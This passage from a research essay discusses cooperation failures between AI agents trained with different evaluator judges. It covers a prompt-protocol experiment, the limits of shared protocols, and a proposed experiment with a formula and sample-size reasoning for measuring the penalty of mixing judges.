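If agents fail because they use different formats or skip steps, developers could fix this by agreeing on a protocol. Sun and colleagues tested a simple version by adding four instructions to the prompt: cite a source for each claim, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the answer before finishing. The instructions recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%) and shortened the average conversation from 18.2 turns to 15.9. The test covered only same-model pairs, but such a large improvement from a prompt change is hard to reconcile with the idea that most failures come from fixed preferences.

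Davidson and colleagues doubt that protocols can solve the whole problem. Nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation or force agents controlled by other parties to follow one. Standard languages for software agents existed in the 1990s, but a 1998 review reported that agents from different vendors still could not communicate.

A protocol also cannot settle every kind of disagreement. It can require coordinates in row and column order, or a field for the reason a reviewer rejected a document, but it cannot make two reviewers agree on how cautious a medical leaflet should be unless the people who write it choose a standard and describe it precisely. If every developer then trains its models to that standard, a mistake in it could affect all of them.

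### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied the evaluator, so none can show whether evaluator-taught preferences cause mixed teams to fail. Researchers could test this directly by first training several copies of one base model with each judge, the same runs they would use to test whether judges pass on their tastes. In a second set of runs, they would train different base models with one judge and keep everything else fixed. They would then pair the models with one another, both before and after training.

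Suppose judge A trains runs $A_1$ and $A_2$, and judge B trains $B_1$ and $B_2$. Let $C(i,j)$ be the average score when runs $i$ and $j$ work together, and let $\bar C_{AB}$ be the average over the four pairings of an A run with a B run. The penalty for mixing judges is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[C(A_1,A_2) + C(B_1,B_2)\big] - \bar C_{AB}$$

Pairing $A_1$ with $A_2$, rather than with a copy of itself, prevents a convention that arose by chance in one run from being mistaken for an effect of the judge. The formula also gives both judges equal weight on each side, so a judge whose agents are simply more capable should not create a penalty.

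Before training, all four runs are the same model, so $D$ is zero apart from noise. If the scores after training were 0.70 for the A pair, 0.66 for the B pair and 0.60 for the mixed pairs (invented figures), $D$ would be 0.08. In the second set, where the runs differ in base model instead of judge, $D$ might already be above zero before training. If it fell after training with one judge, the shared judge would have made the models more compatible. If it stayed the same, pretraining would be the more likely source of the gap.

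A small study would probably miss the effect. Scores in Davidson and colleagues' mixed pairs had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 between games. With 50 games per pairing, the standard error of $D$ would be about 0.04, so a penalty of 0.05 could easily be noise. With 400 games, it would be about 0.013. More games would not reduce the uncertainty from random differences between training runs, so each judge needs several runs.

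The tasks should separate conventions from standards. Some could require agents to coordinate without talking, others could let them talk, and a third group could have one agent decide when the other's work is finished. A program should score the results where possible, since a language model might favour agents related to it, as the studies of preference leakage suggest. Repeating the tests with a shared protocol would show which penalties remain when the agents have clear instructions. As a control, some pairs of training runs could use the average of both judges' scores, as in Kim and Choi's experiment. Any penalty for mixing agents from those runs could not come from a difference in feedback.

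Researchers could start by having the three models from the *QUBRIC* judge-swap experiment work together and review each other's answers, but with only one run per judge, the results could be due to chance.
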